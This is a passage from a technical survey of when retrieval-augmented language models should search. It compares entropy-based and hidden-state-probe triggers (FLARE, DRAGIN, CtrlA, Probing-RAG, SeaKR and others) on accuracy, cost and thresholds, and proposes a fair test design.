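| L-RAG, τ = 1.5 | 54% | 71.6% |
| L-RAG, τ = 1.0 | 74% | 76.0% |
| L-RAG, τ = 0.5 | 92% | 78.2% |
| Always search, passages only | 100% | 77.8% |
| Always search, passages and summary | 100% | 79.8% |

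The fairest comparison is with the last row, because L-RAG also provides the summary. Per 100 questions, L-RAG at τ = 1.0 skips 26 searches and gives 3.8 fewer correct answers than that row. No test used the summary alone, so it's unclear whether using entropy to choose which searches to skip is better than choosing at random.

Correct answers had a mean entropy of 1.72 and wrong ones 2.20, but the two groups overlapped a lot. If both followed normal curves of equal width, the reported effect size would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.62. The mean for correct answers is also above all three thresholds, so the system often searches when the model's answer would have been right.

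*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) computes uncertainty from the token probabilities of a complete answer and retrieves if it is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, more questions skip retrieval, but a smaller share of the answers written without retrieval are correct.

### What the thresholds control

The thresholds work in different directions, which can cause mistakes when an operator switches methods:

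| Method | Searches when | To search more often | Thresholds tested or chosen | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Any token's probability is below θ | Raise θ | 0.4–0.8 | 30–60% of sentences |
| DRAGIN | Any token's score is above θ | Lower θ | 0.6–1.5 | 2.5–4.8 searches per question |
| ETC | The smoothed change in entropy reaches α | Lower α | 0.75–1.5 | 1.3 searches per question |
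| L-RAG | Average early entropy is above τ | Lower τ | 0.5–1.5 | 54–92% of questions |

Searching more often helps only up to a point. FLARE's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once it searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need common sense, accuracy fell once it searched for more than half of sentences. Even one search at the start lowered StrategyQA accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%.

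DRAGIN is less sensitive to its threshold, θ. Accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% as θ rose from 0.3 to 1.0, so an operator could probably raise θ to run fewer searches without losing much accuracy. (The paper labels this test HotpotQA, but the scores at θ = 0.6 exactly match its main 2WikiMultihopQA results.) The best value still depends on the model. For StrategyQA, Su and colleagues chose 0.75 for one Llama 2 model and 1.5 for Vicuna.

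According to Zhang and Pei, searching an outside source typically takes 100–500 milliseconds. In their tests, an answer took 2.3 seconds without retrieval, 6.4 seconds with DRAGIN, which made 64 searches per 1,000 tokens, and 6.8 seconds with FLARE, which made 71. When new documents are placed before the question, the model also has to reprocess the question and the answer so far.

L-RAG's estimated time savings leave out part of this extra work. Voloshyn calculates that, when searches take 500 milliseconds, the system at τ = 1.0 saves 80 milliseconds per question (0.26 × 500 − 50, where 50 is the time for the entropy check). But 74% of questions also require a second attempt at the answer. If each abandoned first attempt took 200 milliseconds beyond the check, that would add an average of 148 milliseconds per question, which is more than the estimated saving.

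None of these scores is a probability of error, so an operator can't set the thresholds directly from the earlier cost formula. The operator can instead have the model answer a few hundred real questions with and without a search, and measure how often searching helps at each score. The results also show cases where the model is wrong and the document collection doesn't contain the answer, so another search would only add delay.

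## Retrieving when hidden states signal missing knowledge

A search can help only if the model lacks a fact and the document collection has it. A search trigger based on the model's hidden states might detect when the model lacks a fact, without mistaking uncertainty between two suitable words for missing knowledge. Researchers have built several such triggers. They measure quite different things, and none of the main ones scores individual claims for falsehood as a hallucination probe does.

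### Confidence as a direction

In *CTRLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for a direction in the hidden states that separates confident from unconfident text, without using labelled errors. They give the model each short statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be a confident person and once after the same instruction with "unconfident" in place of "confident". They then subtract one hidden state from the other at each token to isolate the effect of changing that word. The direction at each layer is the first principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most.

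While the model writes, the system computes a value for each token:

confidence = scale(average over layers of h · v) − τ

Here h is the token's hidden state at a layer, v is that layer's direction and τ is the threshold. The scaling step uses the values of earlier tokens in the same answer. A negative result marks the token as unconfident, unlike a probe score, where a high value is the warning sign.

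The system, called CtrlA, checks one segment at a time, typically a sentence. It ignores stop words and tokens that have appeared before. If any remaining token has a scaled value below τ, it searches and has the model rewrite the segment with the retrieved documents in the prompt. In the sentence about Elsa Varga, suppose "Szeged" has a scaled value of 0.3 and "02" has −0.6. With τ = 0, only "02" triggers a search. With τ = 0.5, "Szeged" would trigger one even if the year were right.

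Raising τ therefore triggers more searches. When Liu and colleagues raised it, performance first improved and then declined, presumably because the extra documents began to interfere with what the model already had right.

CtrlA can form its query by combining the question with the draft segment, leaving out new words with low confidence scores, or by having the model write a search question that would check the segment. The better choice depends on the search engine. On ambiguous questions that need long answers, the model-written question gave an F1 score of 27.3 with an engine that compares meanings, compared with 25.7 for the draft-based query. With keyword search, the draft-based query was slightly better, at 21.6 compared with 21.1.

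The researchers tested the signal itself on 50 questions the model should be able to answer and 50 it shouldn't. It was right on 47 of the first group and 42 of the second. But the answerable questions were ones nursery-school children should be able to answer, such as how many legs a cat has, and the unanswerable ones were matters of opinion, imagination or philosophy. No document could settle those, so a search on any of the 42 would have been useless. The test gives little evidence about whether the signal can distinguish a birth year the model has learned from one it hasn't.

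The direction also seems to respond to tone. In the paper's examples, it picks up words such as "may" and "possible", and descriptions of people who feel unsure of themselves. An appropriate hedge or a biography that mentions a nervous young engineer could therefore trigger a search.

A refusal such as "I don't know" causes the opposite problem, because it can score as confident. Refusals are common in this system, which also pushes the hidden states along an "honesty" direction found in a similar way. A separate module looks for refusal phrases and, when it finds one, searches again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the model still refuses, the system has it answer from memory, which is a poor last resort for a system meant to prevent guessing.

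### Predicting that the answer will be wrong

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing-RAG*, wait until the model has written a short rationale and an answer. They average the hidden states over all these tokens and give the average to small networks at several layers. Each network produces one number in favour of searching and one in favour of stopping. The system adds these up across layers and searches if

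search total + θ > stop total

The first query contains the question, the rationale and the answer, so a wrong answer can lead the search to the wrong documents, as a wrong draft can in FLARE. The model then uses the retrieved documents to answer again, and the probes score the new attempt. The system repeats these steps until the probe scores favour stopping or it reaches its limit.

To get training labels, the researchers had the model answer each question with and without documents and marked each answer right or wrong. They used 26,060 examples, but training on 1,000 lowered average accuracy only from 35.8% to 34.5%.

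Among questions that Gemma-2B answered correctly without documents, a single search at the start made 15–30% of the answers wrong, depending on the dataset. When the probes controlled searching, this fell to 3–9%. The system ran no search on 57% of questions.

A higher θ means more searching, and its effect on accuracy varied:

| θ | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
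|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 37.7% | 32.3% | 47.9% | 8.8% | 44.3% |
| −1 | 39.1% | 34.5% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.3% |
| 0 | 39.1% | 35.5% | 50.5% | 10.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 | 40.1% | 36.5% | 51.5% | 9.6% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 38.9% | 50.7% | 9.4% | 41.3% |

Each figure comes from about 500 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. But the opposite trends on Natural Questions and 2WikiMultihopQA make sense, because a single search at the start raised this model's accuracy slightly on the first and lowered it from 43.0% to 38.4% on the second. The right threshold depends on how useful the documents are, which the probes' labels don't directly measure. If the answer is still wrong after a search, the label indicates that another search is needed, even if there is nothing to find.

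Averaging also limits the method to short text. In a 700-token biography, the five tokens of a wrong date would make up less than 1% of the average, so a developer would have to apply the probes to each sentence separately.

A probe can also predict failure before the model writes anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, forced models to answer without tools and trained a linear probe to predict which tasks they would fail. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and its AUC was 0.89–0.96 across six models. Based on the prediction, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence stating whether the model needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

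Some of the hard tasks were about invented people and events whose details only the tool could supply, so if the model failed without the tool, the tool was worth calling. The same does not necessarily hold for an ordinary document collection, which may not contain the missing information.

Some commercial models already decide when to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five of them about well-known facts and about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions. The two selective models relied partly on wording that pointed to a recent date, and did worse without it. A question about an engineer born in 1911 has no such wording, so a probe might still help with it.

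### Disagreement between samples

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, use hidden states without training a probe. Before each reasoning step, their system samples 20 continuations and takes the hidden state at the end of each one, from the model's middle layer. It then computes the determinant of the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between every pair of these vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s, the determinant is

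1 − s²

For two vectors, the determinant is 0.19 when they nearly agree (s = 0.9) and 0.99 when they have little in common (s = 0.1). With 20 vectors, it also grows as the continuations spread out. The system searches when the determinant is above a threshold. Two sentences that give the same year in different words should have similar hidden states, so different wording should raise the determinant less than different facts do.

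The query is a draft of the next step with the low-probability tokens removed. The system retrieves three passages, adds each to the prompt in turn, measures disagreement again, and keeps the passage that lowers it most. In one example, the model had to compare the lifespans of two film directors, and its draft wrongly gave Alejandro Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929. The uncertainty score was −4.4, above the retrieval threshold of −6. The negative values suggest that the score is a logarithm. The top search result discussed one of his unmade films and left the score almost unchanged. The second result gave the right date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91, so the system chose it.

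On 2WikiMultihopQA, choosing which passage to use improved F1 more than choosing when to search. The full system scored 37.8, which fell to 35.0 when it always took the top result and to 35.7 when it searched at every step.

The method takes a lot of computation because each search requires 20 samples to decide whether to search and another 60 to compare three passages. Yao and colleagues generate the samples in parallel, so 20 take roughly as long as one, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Like other measures of agreement between samples, the method also misses errors the model makes every time.

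### Whether documents would help

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, train directly on the benefit of documents. Their Internal Prober runs the model on the question alone and on the question with five retrieved passages. From the final hidden state of each run it predicts an answer quality, Q₀ without the passages and Q₁ with them. The predicted gain is

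gain = log(Q₁/Q₀)

and the system uses the passages if the gain is positive. If Q₀ is 0.3 and Q₁ is 0.8, the gain is about 0.98. If the passages concern a different Varga and Q₁ is 0.2, the gain is −0.41 and the model answers without them.

Unlike the other systems, this one searches first, using the question itself as the query, and decides afterwards, so it saves no searches. But it generates 82–95% fewer tokens than writing two full answers and comparing them. It trains a separate set of adapters for each of the two runs, so it isn't a plain probe on an unchanged model.

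The documents often did harm, with a negative gain for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. The Internal Prober's predictions had a correlation of 0.35–0.61 with the true gain across two models, two search engines and three datasets. Simple statistics about the question, such as how rare its words are, had correlations of at most 0.14. Dado and colleagues didn't test a hidden-state probe that predicts the gain from the question alone, so these results don't rule one out. Letting the model write the first few tokens of each answer before probing improved the predictions, with little further improvement after about eight tokens.

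Letting the Internal Prober decide whether to use the retrieved passages improved answers modestly. With keyword search, GPT-4o rated the average answer to Natural Questions at 0.477 when the model always used the passages and about 0.50 when the prober decided. Perfect decisions would have raised the rating to 0.558. On HotpotQA, the rating rose from 0.525 to about 0.53. The benefit was generally smaller with a search engine that compares meanings, probably because it returned fewer bad passages to reject.

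### Four different quantities

These systems and the hallucination probe have four different targets:

| Quantity | Who measures it | How |
|---|---|---|
| This span is false | Hallucination probe | Training on claims checked against the web |
| The model is unsure | CtrlA, SeaKR | A direction for confidence, or disagreement between samples |
| The answer will be wrong | Probing-RAG | Training on right and wrong answers |
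| Documents would help | Internal Prober | Training on answer quality with and without passages |

They often agree, which makes it easy to treat them as one signal. They come apart in cases like these, where Varga was born in 1911:

| Case | Span false? | Model unsure? | Answer wrong? | Documents would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses 1902, and no document gives the year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
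| The model always writes 1902, and a document gives 1911 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes 1911, but half its samples give other years | No | Yes | No | No |
| Asked if Varga was born before the First World War, the model writes 1902 and answers "yes" | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |

In the first case, the fact is obscure and the collection lacks it. The first three quantities are accurate and all indicate that the model should search, but the search can't find the fact. It may even return a page about another engineer named Varga, leading the model to replace its guess with that engineer's birth year, which looks better supported.

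A hallucination probe trained on the labels from Obeso and colleagues will probably often flag claims that a web search can't settle, because those labels count such claims as hallucinated. A builder could train a second probe on the same data to distinguish claims that the search settled, as true or false, from those it didn't. The second probe's score would estimate whether a claim is worth looking up.

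The earlier rule for setting a threshold can include this. Let p be the probability that a span is false, f the chance that a search fixes a false span, and d the chance that it spoils a true one. As before, B is the benefit of fixing an error, F is the harm of spoiling a true span, and s is the downside of any search. The system should search when

p > (dF + s)/(dF + fB)

Suppose B and F are both 1, s is 0.05 and d is 0.1. If the collection covers the topic well and f is 0.7, the system should search when the risk of error is above about 0.19. If the collection rarely has the fact and f is 0.05, the threshold is 1, so searching is never justified. Varga's birth year has a calibrated risk of 0.83, so the system should search for it in the first collection but not in the second.

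The threshold also depends on how much harm the documents do. If d is 0.25, within the 15–30% range that a single search produced with Gemma-2B, the threshold for the well-covered topic rises from 0.19 to 0.32. An operator can estimate f and d by running the earlier test on flagged and unflagged sentences, with and without a search.

### Adding retrieval to a streaming probe

The following recipe combines a hallucination probe with the parts of these systems that seem most useful. It works on one sentence at a time, and the reader sees a sentence only after it passes.

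1. Search once with the user's question before the model starts writing.
2. Have the model write a sentence into a buffer, and score each name, date or other span in it.
3. Release the sentence if every span is below the threshold. Ignore spans that the system has already checked.
4. Otherwise, delete the whole sentence from the buffer and from the model's context.
5. Search for the missing fact, using the subject of the question and the deleted sentence without its flagged spans.
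6. Discard passages about the wrong subject, and stop here if none of the rest contains the kind of fact needed.
7. Put the remaining passages in the prompt, labelled with their sources, and have the model write the sentence again from the beginning.
8. Check the new sentence against the passages and release it if they support it.
9. If step 6 or step 8 fails, try one more search with a different query. If that fails too, have the model write the sentence without the doubtful fact.

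In the Varga example, the system deletes the sentence containing "1902" and searches for "Elsa Varga Hungarian bridge engineer born Szeged". If the search engine compares meanings, "When was the engineer Elsa Varga born?" would probably work better. If a passage gives 1911, the model rewrites the sentence with that year. If two searches find nothing, the reader gets a sentence without a year: "Elsa Varga, the Hungarian bridge engineer, was born in Szeged."

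Step 4 deletes the whole sentence because a smaller cut, like DRAGIN's, could leave in an error just before the flagged token. But the model then also rewrites the true parts and may get them wrong. Holding back a 25-token sentence delays the text by half a second at 50 tokens per second.

The query has to keep the name the user asked about, even if the probe flags it, because a search for only "an engineer born in Szeged" could return the wrong person. Names the model introduced are less safe to keep. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that a mistaken linking entity, such as the wrong employer for Varga, can lead all the remaining searches to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

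The pause in step 7 is technically simple. Systems in which the model requests its own searches already stop, insert the results and continue. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* tests this approach on reasoning problems in 2026. Source labels help the model and the reader tell retrieved facts from remembered ones, although in one experiment that Huang reviews, they raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

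Step 8 is the least certain part. A probe trained on answers written from memory may still flag a year the model has just copied from a document, so rerunning the same probe and accepting the sentence only if the score has fallen could reject a correct sentence. In the Jodorowsky example, the passage with the right date lowered the uncertainty score only to −4.91, still well above the threshold for searching. A builder reusing the probe should recalibrate it on text written with documents in the prompt.

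The alternative is to check whether the new text comes from the documents. *CORTEX* (2026) compares the model's hidden states for each token with and without the retrieved documents. Tokens that the documents barely affect are more likely to be unsupported. The method also accounts for evidence that reaches a token through earlier text, and it smooths the scores because unsupported tokens tend to come in runs. Because it only measures whether the documents support the text, it will pass a wrong birth year copied from one of them.

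The limit of two searches is a judgement rather than a measured optimum. Falling back to memory after the last search, as CtrlA does, would bring back the guess that started the process, and writing a less specific sentence avoids that. The system also needs a limit on searches for the whole answer. Prasad and colleagues' strict trigger flagged about 12 spans per answer. If each span led to a 0.3-second search and a rewritten sentence, this would add nearly 10 seconds to an answer that takes 14 seconds to write. Spans in the same sentence can share a search, which would reduce the delay.

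### Has anyone tested this?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a streaming hallucination probe to trigger retrieval in long-form text. Obeso and colleagues used their probe to make a model abstain on short questions, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* lists retrieval as future work. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) uses similar timing, searching between reasoning steps, but it triggers searches with a measure of uncertainty instead of a hallucination probe.

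The closest long-form test is from CtrlA (2024), which had a FActScore of 83.4 on biographies of 500 people, compared with 78.6 for a single search at the start. This is encouraging, but CtrlA also steers the model towards honesty and writes its own queries, so the retrieval trigger may account for only part of the gain. The score also doesn't show how much true content the biographies kept.

A direct test would give every trigger the same queries, documents and number of searches. Huang recommends scoring separately whether the search found the evidence and whether the answer was right, and counting searches and model calls. The comparison should also include a trigger that fires at random as often as the probe does, to separate the probe's contribution from the effect of extra documents and rewriting.

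## How probe triggers and token-probability triggers compare

Without a direct test of a streaming probe as a search trigger, comparisons with token-probability triggers must rely on other evidence. Detection tests compare the signals but don't use them to trigger searches. Retrieval tests compare whole systems, of which the trigger is only one part. A better detector may not lead to better answers, and better answers may take too much computation, so detection accuracy, answer quality and computation need separate comparisons.

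### Detecting errors

A linear probe is clearly better than next-token entropy on long answers. Obeso and colleagues scored the same marked entities with both methods, using the highest token score in each entity. The table shows recall at a 10% false positive rate.

| Test | Model | AUC, entropy | AUC, linear probe | Recall, entropy | Recall, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
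| LongFact | 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own tokens a low probability, did no better than entropy for the 70B model on LongFact (0.71).

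In the earlier example of an answer with 48 true entities and 12 false ones, both triggers would flag 4.8 of the true entities at this setting. With the 70B model's recall on LongFact, the probe would catch 7.7 of the 12 false ones, and entropy would catch 3.6. More than half of the searches triggered by entropy would therefore be for correct claims.

The exception is TriviaQA with the 8B model, where entropy beat the linear probe. In a trivia answer, only the tokens that name the answer matter, so entropy there mostly reflects uncertainty about the fact, while in a long answer it also reflects the choice of what to mention next. This may explain the 8B result, but it doesn't explain why the probe won easily on TriviaQA with the 70B model. For systems that give short answers, entropy is worth trying before paying for labels.

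The test favours the probe in some ways. The same system labelled the probe's training and test data, so the probe can score well by repeating that system's mistakes, while entropy involves no training. Taking the highest score may also put entropy at a disadvantage, since it is often high at the start of a name simply because many names could come next.

These advantages probably don't explain the whole gap, because it is wider on HealthBench, a kind of text the probe wasn't trained on. But the small gains over Li and colleagues' trained baseline suggest that a classifier trained on token probabilities with the same labels would narrow the gap.

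Token-probability triggers can also do no better than chance. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested three signals from the first token of an answer. Their AUCs were 0.77–0.83 on two question sets but 0.45–0.47 on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions. On MedXpertQA, searching at random gave 19.4% correct answers, more than any trigger tested, and always searching gave 27.0%. Asking the model five times didn't help, because it tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The paper didn't test a hidden-state probe, which might have failed too.

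### Getting better answers

Liu and colleagues list these exact-match scores for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | What triggers a search | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| One search at the start | – | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| FLARE | Token probability | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| DRAGIN | Entropy and attention | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| SeaKR | Disagreement between hidden states | 30.2 | 27.9 |
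| CtrlA | Confidence direction in hidden states | 34.3 | 32.3 |

The two systems that read hidden states are well ahead. However, the researchers ran only CtrlA and took the other scores from earlier papers, so prompts and settings may differ. CtrlA's lead over DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA also depends on the model. It was 12.3 points here and 11.8 with Vicuna-13B, but 5.5 with Llama-2-13B.

Baek and colleagues ran every method themselves, with the same models, documents and keyword search engine. These are averages over five datasets:

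| Method | Gemma-2B, accuracy | Gemma-2B, exact match | Mistral-7B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.2 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 17.6 |
| One search at the start | 27.4 | 14.0 | 32.4 | 19.4 |
| FLARE | 21.3 | 11.8 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| DRAGIN | 25.1 | 22.4 | 28.1 | 21.2 |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8 | 22.8 | 34.7 | 23.0 |

With Gemma-2B, Probing-RAG leads DRAGIN by 10.7 points on accuracy but by only 0.4 on exact match. The two metrics seem to differ mainly because DRAGIN writes shorter answers. When asked which armed service the actor Leslie Nielsen trained in, Probing-RAG answered "Royal Canadian Air Force" and DRAGIN answered "Royal Canadian". The reference answer was also "Royal Canadian", so only DRAGIN's incomplete answer counted as an exact match. Accuracy instead favors longer answers, because they have more chances to include the right words. The real difference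 is probably between 0.4 and 10.7 points.

Comparing Probing-RAG with the best simple method for each model is more useful. With Gemma-2B, its accuracy was 6.6 points higher than never searching, and with Mistral-7B, it was 2.3 points higher than searching once.

The probes were trained on questions from three of the five datasets. On the other two, Probing-RAG with Gemma-2B still had higher accuracy than DRAGIN (26.2% vs. 16.8%), but its exact match score was slightly lower (14.5% vs. 15.3%).

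### The study of 35 methods

The largest comparison gives less reason to prefer hidden states. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight published retrieval systems and 27 general uncertainty scores on Llama-3.1-8B, using keyword search and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the general scores, the model first answered from memory, and a small classifier then used the score to decide whether to search once and answer again. One of the simplest scores is mean entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions averaged over the answer.

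Each accuracy column in the table below is an average over three datasets, and the last two columns are averages over all six. The perfect trigger has advance information about whether the model needs a search.

| Method | Accuracy, single-fact questions | Accuracy, linked-fact questions | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3 | 29.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
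| Mean entropy | 48.7 | 29.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 34.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 44.3 | 31.3 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Perfect trigger | 56.8 | 37.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The researchers conclude that simple uncertainty scores beat the complex systems on single-fact questions and match them on linked ones, with far less computation. The table supports the claim about single-fact questions, but on linked questions DRAGIN is 4.4 points ahead of mean entropy, which seems too much to call a match. DRAGIN may be ahead because it searches more. It ran about three searches per linked question, while the entropy method never ran more than one.

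Mean entropy also triggered a search for nearly all linked questions (93–100%), so its accuracy was almost the same as always searching, but it used about twice as many model calls. It was more useful on TriviaQA, where always searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. Mean entropy triggered a search for 30% of those questions and reached 65.0%.

*Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) shows when such a gain is possible. Let Δ be the change in accuracy that a search would bring, U the uncertainty score and τ the threshold. Compared with always searching, a trigger changes average accuracy by

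−E[Δ × (1 if U ≤ τ, 0 if not)]

A trigger gives more accurate answers than always searching only if searching would have made the skipped answers worse on average. If searching turns 4% of answers from right to wrong, even a perfect trigger can beat always searching by at most 4 points. When retrieved documents rarely make answers worse, the main benefit of a better trigger is fewer searches.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted whether the model could answer without documents. These are the AUCs:

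| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

DRAGIN gave some of the best answers, but its score was little better than chance at predicting what the model knew. Its good answers therefore probably come from searching repeatedly and writing good queries. The test is a little unfair to DRAGIN because it uses the score to judge whole questions, while the score is meant to pick out one token in an answer.

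SeaKR had the highest AUC of the four on all three single-fact datasets, but it did poorly on linked questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA its AUC was well below 0.5, which means its uncertainty scores tended to be lower for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

None of the 35 methods was a streaming probe trained on labelled errors, so the study is only indirect evidence about such probes. The paper also concludes that scores based on internal states are harder to generalise, but that conclusion rests on mathematical measures of the scores' complexity.

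A probe that flags Elsa Varga's birth year may mostly be detecting that Varga is obscure, and Wikipedia page views could show that without a probe. The follow-up study, *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), used the same model and datasets but based the decision to look something up on the question alone, using features such as question type and how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the names in it. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best group of features and the best uncertainty score both reached 38.4%. On Natural Questions, the features were slightly behind, at 49.8% against 51.2%. Choosing the best group separately for each dataset makes the features look somewhat better than they are.

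### What differs besides the trigger

Turning off CtrlA's honesty steering lowered its exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 36.9% to 34.9% with Mistral-7B. If steering also adds about two points with Llama-2-7B, CtrlA would score about 32% without it, still some ten points above DRAGIN, so steering would explain little of that lead.

**Queries and search engines.** Liu and colleagues also tried different queries on PopQA, a set of short questions about particular people and things. With Wikipedia as the only source and a search engine that compares meanings, accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 44.1% depending on the query. Switching to keyword search lowered the best score to 37.7%. Changing the query or search engine can easily hide a difference between two triggers or create an apparent one.

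CtrlA's main score on PopQA, achieved with web access, is 61.8%, compared with 48.3% for FLARE. No version of CtrlA restricted to Wikipedia scored above 44.1%, so the comparison is useful only if FLARE had web access too. The 2WikiMultihopQA scores don't have this problem, because CtrlA used only keyword search for them.

**Number of searches.** On 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE averaged 0.94 searches per question, DRAGIN 2.84 and CtrlA 2.01 (with Mistral-7B). More searching therefore doesn't explain CtrlA's lead over DRAGIN, but it might explain part of its lead over FLARE. In Baek and colleagues' tests with Gemma-2B, DRAGIN averaged 5.4 searches and Probing-RAG 0.8. Since even one search lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy, DRAGIN may have lost points by searching too much, and a higher threshold might have helped it.

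Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset for the simple scores and reported the best one, but kept the published systems' original settings, which favours the simple scores. In the Probing-RAG tests, by contrast, the hidden-state method was the one trained on most of the datasets.

All these answer tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters, several of them from 2023. Irrelevant documents easily mislead such models, so triggers that search rarely have an advantage in these tests. Irrelevant documents might not mislead a newer, larger model, which would also answer more questions correctly without searching.

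Together, these differences can reverse a ranking. On 2WikiMultihopQA, SeaKR beat DRAGIN by 8.2 points in the Llama-2 scores above, but DRAGIN beat SeaKR by 5.8 points in the 35-method study. That study used a different model, different settings and a different way of marking answers, but both triggers used the same signals.

Whether better detection seems to improve answers also depends on which systems are compared. In the 35-method study, the researchers found no significant link across published systems between predicting what the model knows and answering well. Baek and colleagues varied only the threshold and the number of layers with probes in Probing-RAG, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the probes' performance and answer quality. Better detection probably helps when the rest of the system stays the same.

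### What each trigger costs

Reading the signal takes very little time. Sun and colleagues found that a linear probe that reads every layer once per question took less than 0.7 milliseconds. Rewriting text takes much longer, and how much the system rewrites depends on when the trigger fires.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, therefore count separately the work before the decision, the work if the system skips the search and the work if it searches. Suppose an answer takes 2 seconds to write, a sentence 0.5 seconds and a search 0.3 seconds. Half of all questions trigger one search:

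| Trigger | Average time per question |
|---|---|
| Always search first | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 seconds |
| Score the prompt, then search if needed | 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.15 seconds |
| Score each sentence and rewrite the flagged one | 2 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 2.4 seconds |
| Score the finished answer and rewrite all of it | 2 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 2) = 3.15 seconds |

Scoring the finished answer to decide whether to search takes longer than always searching, even though it halves the number of searches. The mean-entropy method in the 35-method study, which works this way, uses far less computation than DRAGIN or SeaKR but isn't necessarily faster than a plain search at the start. If each search has a fee, running fewer searches may still make scoring worthwhile.

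The system takes almost the same time whether it scores sentences with a probe or with entropy. The extra work for a probe comes mainly before deployment, because someone has to label training data and check the probe again when the model changes. A probe also needs access to hidden states, which some commercial models don't provide. SeaKR doesn't need labels but needs more computation, with 10 to 15 model calls per question in the 35-method study.

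### A fair test

For long answers, a test that changes only the trigger could work like this:

1. Choose one recent model, one search engine, one document collection, one way of writing queries and one prompt for rewriting.
2. Have the model write a few hundred long answers without searching.
3. For every sentence, run a search, rewrite the sentence with the documents, and have an independent checker grade both versions.
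4. Score each original sentence with a trained probe, with entropy, and with a classifier trained on token probabilities using the probe's labels. Add question features and random scores as baselines.
5. For each method, take the 20% of sentences with the highest scores. Count the errors a search would fix and the true claims it would spoil. Repeat at 40% and 60%.
6. Run the best triggers live on new questions, and measure true claims, false claims, searches and time.

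Step 3 takes a lot of computation but only has to be done once. Every trigger then chooses from the same sentences with the same outcomes, so any difference between triggers comes from which sentences they choose. The live run is still necessary because rewriting a sentence changes the text that follows.

For the live run, each trigger needs a threshold that gives the intended search rate. *Retrieval as a Decision* sets the threshold from a sample of earlier scores. For a 40% search rate, the threshold is the value that 40% of those scores exceed.

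The rate may still come out wrong on new questions. Qian and colleagues set thresholds for seven triggers to search on 50% of questions, using five random splits of the data. On HotpotQA, the triggers went over 50% on about two-thirds of the new samples, though the average rates were only 49–52%. The researchers also tried lowering the target by a safety margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of questions used to set the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of a larger deviation. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For one trained trigger, using the margin lowered the search rate from 51.6% to 46.5% and accuracy from 33.8% to 32.0%. A five-point difference in search rate between two triggers can therefore be enough to produce a difference of nearly two points in accuracy.

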